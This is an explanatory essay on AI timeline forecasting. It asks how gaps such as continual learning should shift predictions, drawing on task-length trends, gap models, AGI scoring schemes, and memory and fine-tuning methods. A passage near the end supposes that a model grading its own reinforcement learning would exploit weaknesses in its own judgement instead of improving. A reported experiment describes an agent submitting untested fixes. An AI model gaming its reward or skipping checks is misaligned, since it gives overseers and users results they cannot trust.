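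Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, rejects the principle in some cases. He argues that a person can rationally predict which way their own beliefs will move, and uses this to explain political polarisation. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* (2023), a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. Dorst's cases involve evidence that people cannot be sure how to read, and much of the evidence about AI's abilities is like that. Even so, if the forecaster can say how likely each trial result is and what they would conclude from it, the arithmetic above rules out a predictable shift.

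### Gaps that a trend already reflects

The worked example began with a forecast that gave the missing ability a definite weight, but many real forecasts begin with a trend. If the AI systems behind the trend always had the gap, the trend already reflects how much the gap has held them back so far, and a forecaster who lowers the forecast further because of the gap may be counting it twice.

The trend in task length shows how much one bottleneck can move a forecast. In May 2026, models managed three-hour tasks. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is one-year tasks, or roughly 2,000 working hours, which is a little over nine doublings away. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that would take about 37 months.

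Now suppose that the length would double every three months if models could learn as they worked. Their inability to do so then makes each doubling take a third longer, and the four-month figure already includes that delay. A forecaster who reads about the bottleneck and adds another third counts the delay twice. The doubling time becomes five and a third months, and the wait becomes 50 months, a year longer.

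A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and extend the trend without accounting for a gap that has not slowed it yet. This could happen if a three-hour task requires hardly any learning on the job, while a six-month project requires a lot. Greenblatt thought that people use much the same skills for tasks of a few months as for tasks of a few years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for a project of several months. If the same is true of AI, the past trend could hold until tasks reach some critical length and then flatten. So a forecaster needs to know whether the gap already lowered AI systems' performance on the tasks used to measure the trend.

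### Task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) built METR's trend from 170 software engineering and research tasks that people had also completed. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which it succeeded 50 percent of the time, then plotted that length against the model's release date.

A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that the result measures the learning gap directly. A system that could fully absorb what it discovered during a task would have no obvious reason to fail just because the task was long. On this view, any visible limit on task length shows how poorly in-context learning substitutes for continual learning. The reader thought a real advance might remove the limit altogether. A forecaster who accepts this should not subtract anything further for the gap and should allow for a sudden upward break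 in the trend.

The argument holds for learning within a task. But METR's tasks are self-contained enough for a skilled person who has never met the employer to do them, so they hardly test what Patel's video editor had learned. The trend may capture much of the relevant gap if the milestone is an automated researcher inside an AI company, but it captures less if the milestone is the automation of white-collar work in general.

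Training aimed at particular skills makes the trend harder to interpret. Patel's December 2025 essay cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who warned against crediting better test scores only to larger models and clever research. He pointed out that companies also spend billions of dollars on training material. When this material resembles the test, scores can rise faster than the ability to do unfamiliar work. The trend would then leave out some of the weakness Patel had in mind.

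METR has tried to find out how far the trend extends to less tidy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on an updated set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lack of judgement is a different gap from lack of continual learning, though people often acquire judgement on the job. A trend based on checkable tasks does not fully account for either gap.

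Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the ratio stayed constant, a forecaster could push the forecast back 20 months and otherwise keep the trend. That delay would be too short if the ratio is growing. Naam thinks it is, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

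Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80 percent reliability. If more than a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible or hopelessly vague, even a perfect worker would never reach the threshold. It would also be wrong to blame the whole discrepancy on a lack of continual learning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report from which Naam took the company's data, describes uneven performance across kinds of research work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Such a large difference between kinds of work would be odd if an inability to accumulate experience were the only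 problem.

The assumed growth rate can move the date further than a correction for the gap. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post on LessWrong, put growth in task length at about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the same nine or so doublings take about five and a half years instead of three. The details of the curve-fitting matter much less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' results at 50 percent reliability by up to 20 percent, which is less than six weeks' progress at the faster rate.

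### Coding speed-up and revenue

The AI Futures Project has looked for trends closer to real work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding speed-up, which is how much faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An engineer who works twice as fast has a speed-up of 2. The forecasters subtract 1, so that no benefit counts as zero, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate.

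Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting figure, the present speed-up from AI, is very uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4 in an April 2026 survey, and may well have been too high. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2029, and a speed-up of 4 puts it in the autumn of 2027.

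Engineers at these companies work for months on the same large body of code. If an assistant forgets how the code fits together, the engineer has to explain it again, and the lost time reduces the speed-up. This trend therefore already includes some of the effect of the missing ability, where Patel expected it to appear. Lengthening the five-month doubling time merely because the assistants forget would count that effect twice.

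A single bottleneck can still limit how far the trend goes. Suppose a tenth of an engineer's time goes on work that depends on long experience of one company's code, and AI gives no help with it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the engineer would work only ten times as fast, so a speed-up of 20 would be impossible. Today's figures would not reveal this limit, because an overall speed-up of 2 could come from AI doubling the speed of all the work, or from AI making nine-tenths of it two and a quarter times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged. The two cases would differ clearly only as the overall speed-up approached ten. Similarly, in its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

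Revenue is the broadest of the project's measures. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total annualized revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had passed $10 billion. Customers were paying for models that could not learn on the job. If that limitation makes a model less useful to an employer, the employer pays less for it or does not buy it, so the revenue figures already reflect the loss.

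Revenue also depends on prices, available chips and how quickly firms adopt new tools, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to one gap. The present growth can't continue for long either, because three more years at ten times a year would turn $10 billion into $10 trillion, roughly a third of the annual output of the United States. Growth might slow because customers had run out of tasks that an AI with poor memory can do, or for reasons unrelated to ability. Someone who extends the revenue trend for one year has probably allowed for the gap, but extending it for three years requires a view about what would slow it.

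Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found that forecasts based on task length, coding speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which they took as mildly encouraging. This agreement gives some protection against an error in any one measure, but much less against a gap that matters only for longer or more independent work, because all three trends come from the same generations of models, when people still did that work.

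### Margins for unknown obstacles

Careful forecasters also assign some probability to obstacles they have not thought of. When someone names one, part of that probability should move to it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that some unidentified obstacle will delay the milestone. As in the earlier example, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 20 percent with an obstacle and 60 percent without one, so the forecast is 48 percent. The forecaster then concludes that continual learning has a 30 percent chance of being such an obstacle.

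If continual learning is what the margin was meant to cover, the forecast stays at 48 percent. If the forecaster keeps the whole margin and adds continual learning as a separate risk, the chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, and the forecast falls to 40 percent. It might be more reasonable to cut the margin from 30 to 10 percent, since other surprises remain possible. The chance of avoiding both is then 63 percent and the forecast is 45 percent, so three points of the eight-point fall were justified. Combining several named gaps is harder, because they may share a cause or a solution.

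The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder show how different these margins can be. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030 and his 90th percentile was October 2070. Lifland's forecast already allowed for an ability that takes decades to develop, so naming continual learning as a bottleneck might change his explanation of the long tail more than its length. Kokotajlo's allowed for much less delay, so a convincing case that an Automated Coder needs human-like learning, and that such learning is a long way off, should have moved him more. But he had already considered the ability and expected it fairly soon, so naming it would not have told him anything new either.

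Naming an obstacle is sometimes a reason to widen the margin. A forecaster who has listed every requirement they can think of, and then learns of an important one they missed, has evidence that the list is less complete than they thought. In the example, they might keep the margin at 20 percent instead of cutting it to 10, which would put the forecast at about 42 percent. They should narrow the margin a little if well-informed critics search for several years and find nothing new.

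## Forecasting from a list of gaps

Most studies of what AI systems lack identify several gaps. A forecaster must decide how to combine them, and people have drawn very different forecasts from similar lists.

### The latest of several dates

A milestone that requires every ability on a list arrives when the last gap closes, but a forecast gives a range of dates for each gap. Suppose a list has five gaps, each with an independent 50 percent chance of closing by the end of 2030. The chance that all five will have closed by then is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. The median date for the milestone is therefore later than 2030, even though 2030 is the median for each gap.

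If the five gaps are alike, each has a one-in-five chance of closing last. Closing one of them a month sooner would therefore bring the milestone forward by only about six days on average, because another gap would usually still be open. Adding a gap to the list that will almost certainly close early, as arithmetic did, barely changes the date.

A list also changes how the forecast spreads probability over time. Even if each gap has a constant hazard rate, the milestone is very unlikely in the first year, because all five gaps would have to close within that year. The milestone's hazard rate then rises as gaps close.

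### Scores that add up

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The ten abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

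Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, then considered with Hiscott how hard the remaining gaps would be to close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) distinguished between ordinary research, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and changes as large as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
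|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Little or none |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Ordinary research |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary research |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | A breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Ordinary research |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Ordinary research |
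| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Ordinary research |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary research |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 | |

Long-term memory storage is the paper's term for continual learning. A system with full marks for everything else would score 90 percent even if it forgot each day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this to amnesia and recommended publishing the ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights and doubted that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent. Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because no average shows which ability will reach the required level last. If memory counted for 30 percent, a system without it could still score 70 percent.

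The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace, it would pass 95 in the autumn of 2028. But the total cannot pass 90 without memory. Both models scored zero on memory, so the trend gives no information about the ability that has to improve most.

Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A score above 95 requires more than half marks for memory, so his forecast implies at least a 50 percent chance of a large advance in continual learning by the end of 2028. That chance must be higher if other gaps might also stay open. For example, if six other abilities each had an independent 95 percent chance of improving enough, and the score required all of them, continual learning would need a 68 percent chance.

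Khoja's figures imply that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has about a 20 percent chance of arriving each year until the end of 2028 and about a 37 percent chance in each of the next two years. A rising chance makes sense when several gaps have to close, although Patel expected the yearly chance to fall after 2030. Khoja later wrote, in a note added to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, that newer models had made him more confident in both of his figures.

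The evidence that ordinary research would close the other gaps was uneven. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, compared with a human average of 88.9 percent. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary research to be enough, because general progress tends to raise many abilities together. But they had no upward trend on IntPhys 2 to support this, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that understanding the physical world may require more fundamental advances. If he is right, continual learning might not be the last gap to close.

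Memory is required for this milestone because Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to detect each ability itself, no matter how well a system compensates for lacking it.

### A list from interviews

*Understanding AI Trajectories*, an October 2025 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), considers the more practical milestone of AI that can automate most cognitive labour. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its researchers. They identified eight indicators of progress on the limitations of current systems.

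AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the report, discusses the limitations under six headings:

- Work whose quality is hard to check, such as strategic decisions whose results take years to appear.
- Tasks that take people a long time.
- Complex environments. For example, when Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, it did not make a profit.
- Reliability, including knowing when an answer might be wrong.
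- Adaptability, which includes learning on the job.
- Original insight, whose absence most of the experts considered a major shortcoming.

AISI concluded that AI would need to improve in all of these areas before it could reliably automate most cognitive labour. The summary does not give a date for this milestone or a probability that AI will overcome every limitation.

Most of the experts AISI interviewed believed that scaling up language models further would be enough to produce AGI. AISI chose them because it wanted to examine relatively near-term barriers. Researchers who think AI needs a new approach might have produced a different list. Even so, some interviewees thought that AGI would be impossible without continual learning.

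The limitations overlap, so counting them gives a poor idea of how much work remains. For instance, a more reliable system should also manage longer tasks and might handle a complex environment better.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* and *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, show that a list of gaps does little by itself to settle when AGI will arrive. The post names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Several are close to gaps that *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* discusses, but the post argues that language models have made no progress on any of them and that AGI is therefore not near. The two disagree about whether solving these problems requires new basic science.

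### Adding the waits

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with FutureSearch on *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*. It estimates when an AI company will develop a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models starts from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters then estimated how long it would take to close each remaining gap. The table gives their median estimates, in months at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

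| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

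Lifland and Jurkovic defined each step as everything before it plus one more ability and estimated only the extra time, so these figures can be added to find when the last gap closes. Adding them would be wrong if each measured the whole time needed to close a gap, since researchers can work on several at once. Connected projects add little more than a month to Lifland's total because he thought a system that had closed the earlier gaps would already have most of the necessary skills. A forecaster who overlooks some of the overlap between gaps will make the total too long, and a longer list gives more chances to do so.

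The simulation drew the time needed to close each gap with a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap took unusually long to close in a simulated future, the others usually did too. It then shortened the total time to allow for AI speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no existing benchmark could test their estimates for the later gaps.

A physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast in June 2025. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted that they had combined parts of the gaps model badly and largely agreed that the RE-Bench stage was pointless. They also conceded that Lifland's estimate for large bodies of code might be inconsistent with simulations in which progress on long tasks accelerated. They rejected the objection that the model was too complicated for so little data. They replied that without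 the extra parts they would have had to make many of the same adjustments by intuition, and that putting numbers on them let other people see the assumptions.

The corrections that most clearly changed the dates had little to do with the list of gaps. titotal had found a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Fixing it pushed the median back by about nine months in the simpler of the two models, which extended METR's trend in task length. In May 2025 Lifland had already revised the gaps model, moving its median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly by changing assumptions about the pace of research. The team's next model dropped the separate gaps and extended the trend in task length, with the option of adding one extra gap. Dropping the separate gaps makes it harder to count an overlap twice, but also harder to see which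 obstacles a forecaster is worried about.

### Gaps that close together

Correlation between gaps can matter more than the number of gaps. Suppose each of five gaps has a 60 percent chance of closing in time. If they are independent, the chance that all five close is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent.

Now suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Each gap has a 95 percent chance of closing in time if progress is fast and a 25 percent chance if it is slow, which still averages to 60 percent. But all five gaps close 77 percent of the time when progress is fast and 0.1 percent of the time when it is slow, so the overall chance that all five close is 39 percent, nearly five times what it would be if the gaps were independent.

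Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier gaps have closed. The first gap has a 60 percent chance of closing. If it does, progress is probably fast, so the chance for the second rises to 80 percent. The chances for the remaining three are about 90, 94 and 95 percent. Multiplying all five gives 39 percent again.

A sixth gap of the same kind would lower the forecast only from 39 to 37 percent. If it had the same 60 percent chance of closing but depended on a discovery unrelated to the general pace of progress, the forecast would fall to 23 percent. Khoja and Hiscott saw continual learning as closer to this second kind, because it was the only gap they thought needed a breakthrough. The useful figure for such a gap is its chance of closing if everything else goes well.

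Real AI abilities seem to be partly correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that a variety of AI abilities are strongly related to the computing power used in training. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the scores in *A Definition of AGI* rose while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed stayed the same. A forecaster who expected general progress to raise all ten scores would have been wrong about those three, though treating the ten as independent would probably have made the forecast too pessimistic.

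### Multiplying through many stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many necessary stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying, a method that can make almost anything look unlikely. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each. But if Trump survived the first four, that would have shown that the original doubts about him were mistaken, so his chances in the last two should have been much better than even.

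Critics made a similar complaint about Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The paper requires AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and multiplies ten probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
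| Companies develop cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

One critic objected that many of the steps were positively correlated, so the chance of all ten was higher than the product of their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their figures already assumed success in the earlier steps. For example, their estimate for chips and electricity would have been much lower than 46 percent if they had considered that step alone. They also addressed the multiple-stage fallacy in the paper as a risk of their method.

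The product is right if the conditional estimates are, but those estimates are hard to make. Someone judging the fifth step has to imagine a world in which the first four have succeeded, where robots are already in mass production and cheap AI learns faster than people. It is easy to keep judging the step from today's world, and a small error in the same direction at every step has a large effect on the result. Doubling the odds of each step would raise the result about eightfold, from 0.4 to 3.3 percent, though transformative AGI by 2043 would still be unlikely by the paper's demanding definition.

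The running-cost step also lowers the product a lot. Without it, the product would be 2.5 percent. In the reply to titotal, Kokotajlo recalled that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 needs, which he thought was far too high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their result was much lower than they would otherwise have guessed. They trusted the calculation over the guess, but such a large difference is also a reason to recheck the steps. They did expect much higher chances after 2043.

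### How detail changes an estimate

Psychologists have found that dividing a possibility into parts changes how likely people think it is. *Support Theory*, a 1994 article by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, describes an experiment with 120 Stanford students. Half of them estimated the probability that various causes had killed a person chosen at random from those who died the previous year. Some of these students judged "natural causes" as a single category, while others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. The single category averaged 58 percent, but the separate averages added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the corresponding figures were 32 and 53 percent.

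Natural causes actually accounted for about 92 percent of deaths. Dividing a category raised its estimate whether or not the estimate had been too low, which improved the estimate for natural causes and worsened the one for unnatural causes.

A forecaster who reads about eight specific obstacles to AGI may think failure more likely than one who considers "some technical obstacle", even if both know the same facts. Listing eight ways to reach AGI could have the opposite effect. A chain of necessary steps breaks down only the ways to fail, which may partly explain why forecasts built on such chains give low probabilities of AGI.

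Estimates of time show a similar pattern. In all three experiments in their 2008 paper, *Allocating Time to Future Tasks*, Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt found that people set aside significantly more time in total for the parts of a task than for the task as a whole. The difference remained in the third experiment, where participants marked their estimates on a timeline instead of writing numbers, so rounding probably does not explain it.

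In the original *AI 2027* forecast, Lifland's gaps model gave a median 16 months later than his simpler task-length model. Dividing the work into seven gaps may have contributed to the difference, although the gaps model also included difficulties that the simpler one treated less directly. The later date was not necessarily worse, because people often underestimate how long work will take, and Forsyth and Burt suggested that considering the parts might reduce this bias. But their participants were scheduling ordinary tasks, which is very different from predicting when researchers will make a discovery.

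### Obstacles missing from the list

People also pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including a category for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram gave this category a probability of about 8 percent. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Their probability for the "other" category should have risen to about 47 percent to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14 percent.

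The LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* makes a related objection to the gaps model, which is that people are poor at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones on the list. One reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding or AGI. AISI also warned that new bottlenecks might emerge.

The *AI 2027* forecasters left room for missing items. The row for other gaps makes up about 13 percent of Lifland's total and 20 percent of FutureSearch's. Because it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting inside a model, as *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* notes, they also adjusted the results for outside influences such as geopolitics. This moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030 and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress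 had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. That supports some allowance for delay, but the slower progress could also have come from known obstacles that were harder than expected.

If the example of fast and slow progress also includes an independent 20 percent chance that an unlisted gap will block the milestone, the forecast should be 31 percent. Leaving out the unlisted gap gives 39 percent, while including it but treating the five listed gaps as independent gives 6 percent. With these numbers, ignoring correlation is the much larger error. If the listed gaps were nearly certain to close, most of the remaining risk would come from the unlisted one. The right allowance for unlisted gaps depends partly on how often earlier lists proved incomplete. Even the reply defending the gaps model acknowledged that people once thought a machine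 would need general intelligence to master chess.

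## Whether the gap has to be closed at all

A capability gap delays a milestone only if AI systems cannot reach the milestone without closing the gap. In August 2026, Patel still thought this was true of doing whole jobs. He wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI could not do such jobs as well as people if it had to rely on files of notes between sessions. But developers also have other ways to carry a model's experience forward.

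### Notes and skill files

The simplest route leaves the model's weights unchanged. An agent finishes a job, receives a correction and writes the lesson in a text file. At the start of the next session, the program that runs the agent copies the file into the model's input, and the model adapts to it through in-context learning. If the file grows too long, the agent moves parts of it into skill files, each with instructions for one kind of task. It opens a skill file only when it needs those instructions. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use files like these.

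Files can hold facts, procedures, an employer's stated preferences and whole examples of past work. People can read them, correct them and keep them indefinitely. They can also stay useful after the model that wrote them is replaced. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on agents whose weights stay fixed, cites two studies in which skill files developed with one model also helped other models.

But the agent has to notice a lesson, put it into words, and apply it in the right place in a later session. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a rule for repairing errors at the edges of a range, such as the last item in a list. If all its tasks share one memory, the agent may retrieve the rule in tasks about ordering, where it may not apply. Rewriting notes can also damage them. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites research from the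 same year that found useful memories became faulty when language models kept updating them.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material. To use it for learning on the job, a company records recent work, judges which attempts went well and trains the model to make similar attempts more likely. It then checks that the model's other abilities have not declined before releasing the new version. Mixing in older material reduces forgetting. Another common precaution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Transformer compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. A note works for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

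Fine-tuning can make a model retain habits that nobody has put into words, without taking up room in the model's input. It is worse for learning from a single remark, because one example provides little training data and somebody still has to judge the result. When a better model comes out, the company has to repeat the training.

The programming tool Cursor has already retrained its Composer model on customers' sessions as often as every five hours. In his 2025 reply to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Kokotajlo expected companies to add a training run every week and later every day, which would give them a crude form of continual learning in early 2027. But frequent updates to a model that all customers share do not give each customer an assistant that knows their taste.

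Giving each customer separate weights could be expensive, because chips run a model efficiently when they answer many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimated that one large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and thought that an individual with a full set of personal weights might need over a hundred times as much computation for the same work. A large company could generate enough requests by itself. Adding a small LoRA for each customer would avoid much of the cost if the LoRA could hold everything the job required. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the investment firm's website, introduces Engram, a start-up that is trying to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

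### Weights that change during use

The most ambitious route is a new learning algorithm that changes a model's weights as it works, without a separate training run. Google's Titans design puts a small memory network beside a large model whose weights stay fixed. When the input is unexpected, the memory network updates its weights to predict similar input better. Nested Learning, a later Google design, has layers that change at different speeds, so fast weights adjust at once to new information while slow weights preserve what the model learned earlier.

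At full size, such a method might retain both facts and skills, including skills that nobody could write down. So far researchers have shown it only in small systems. HOPE, the model Google built to test Nested Learning, had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably just making the model forget a little less. He also pointed out that people still had to supply neatly packaged data, and that when several learning systems run side by side, it is hard to tell which one caused an error.

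Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and his colleagues developed.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a 27-billion-parameter model that can change its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a short comment on their paper, Stephen Downes (2026) wrote that people might later see it as a major turning point. In the test he describes, the researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. Learning from months of ordinary work is harder to test, because there is no undamaged version to compare the result with.

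### The case for files and context

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic in February 2026 after using new coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When he started a complex project, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier ones. It might point out that two months earlier, a tool he planned to use had needed an extra step to prepare the data. An engineer picks up this kind of knowledge over weeks of work, so Ball saw it as a form of on-the-job learning that required no breakthrough. This approach suits programming unusually well, because a programmer's past work is already in files.

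Mowshowitz argues that a better model comes out every few months, so an employer who has trained special weights must train them again or stay one model behind, while files carry over to the new model. In February he expected that skills and context would solve the problem well enough, and that this would be clear within the year.

In his 2025 reply to Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz also argued that many employees cost their firm more than they earn it for years while they learn the job, but hardly anyone had put similar work into preparing a model for one job. He thought some of Patel's complaints had simple remedies. For example, if Claude Code kept undoing an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why the improvement was there. If Mowshowitz is right, Patel's hundred hours of experiments are weak evidence about what files can do.

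The economist Samuel Hammond gave a more technical reason. As a language model reads its input, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text and uses them in later steps. Its weights stay the same, but it behaves as if they had changed slightly. Hammond expects developers to find ways to compress these stored results into a small change to the weights, so that the next session can start with an empty input. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a related method in February 2026, in which one network reads a document and produces a small weight change, called a LoRA, for another network. But Hammond thinks true continual learning may not add much while companies keep releasing smarter models every few months.

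A controlled comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) supports this view, at least over short periods. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of 21 to 44 related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one codebase. The agent could reread its earlier attempts, train its weights on them, or do both. The researchers scored each task before the agent had practised it, so only experience from other tasks could help. The table gives the best result for each approach.

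| What the agent carried forward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changed weights | 37.0% |
| Earlier attempts in its input | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Rereading earlier attempts produced about nine-tenths of the combined gain, but it also made the agent increasingly likely to submit fixes for database queries without first testing anything on the database. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this testing.

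The database sequence was the longest of the four, and the only one in which changing the weights alone did better than rereading alone, by 33.1 to 32.7 percent. That difference is too small to mean much. But if changing the weights helps more as experience accumulates, a test with a few dozen tasks would miss most of the benefit. Mirtaheri and colleagues would probably have got much the same result whether or not a six-month job requires changes to the weights, so their result should barely change a forecast for white-collar automation.

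### A difference of degree or of kind

Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they see it from the result. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, with the model's own judgement providing some of the scores.

But the model would learn to exploit any weakness in its own judgement instead of doing the job better, and its slower learning from each attempt would matter most when outside feedback was rare. Greenblatt saw steady improvement in both self-checking and learning speed. He also expected companies to compensate by building many practice tasks, using a lot of computation where feedback was scarce, and giving every copy what one model had learned. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently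 as the best people. If he is right, the gap has to narrow before AI can automate AI research, but it does not have to close.

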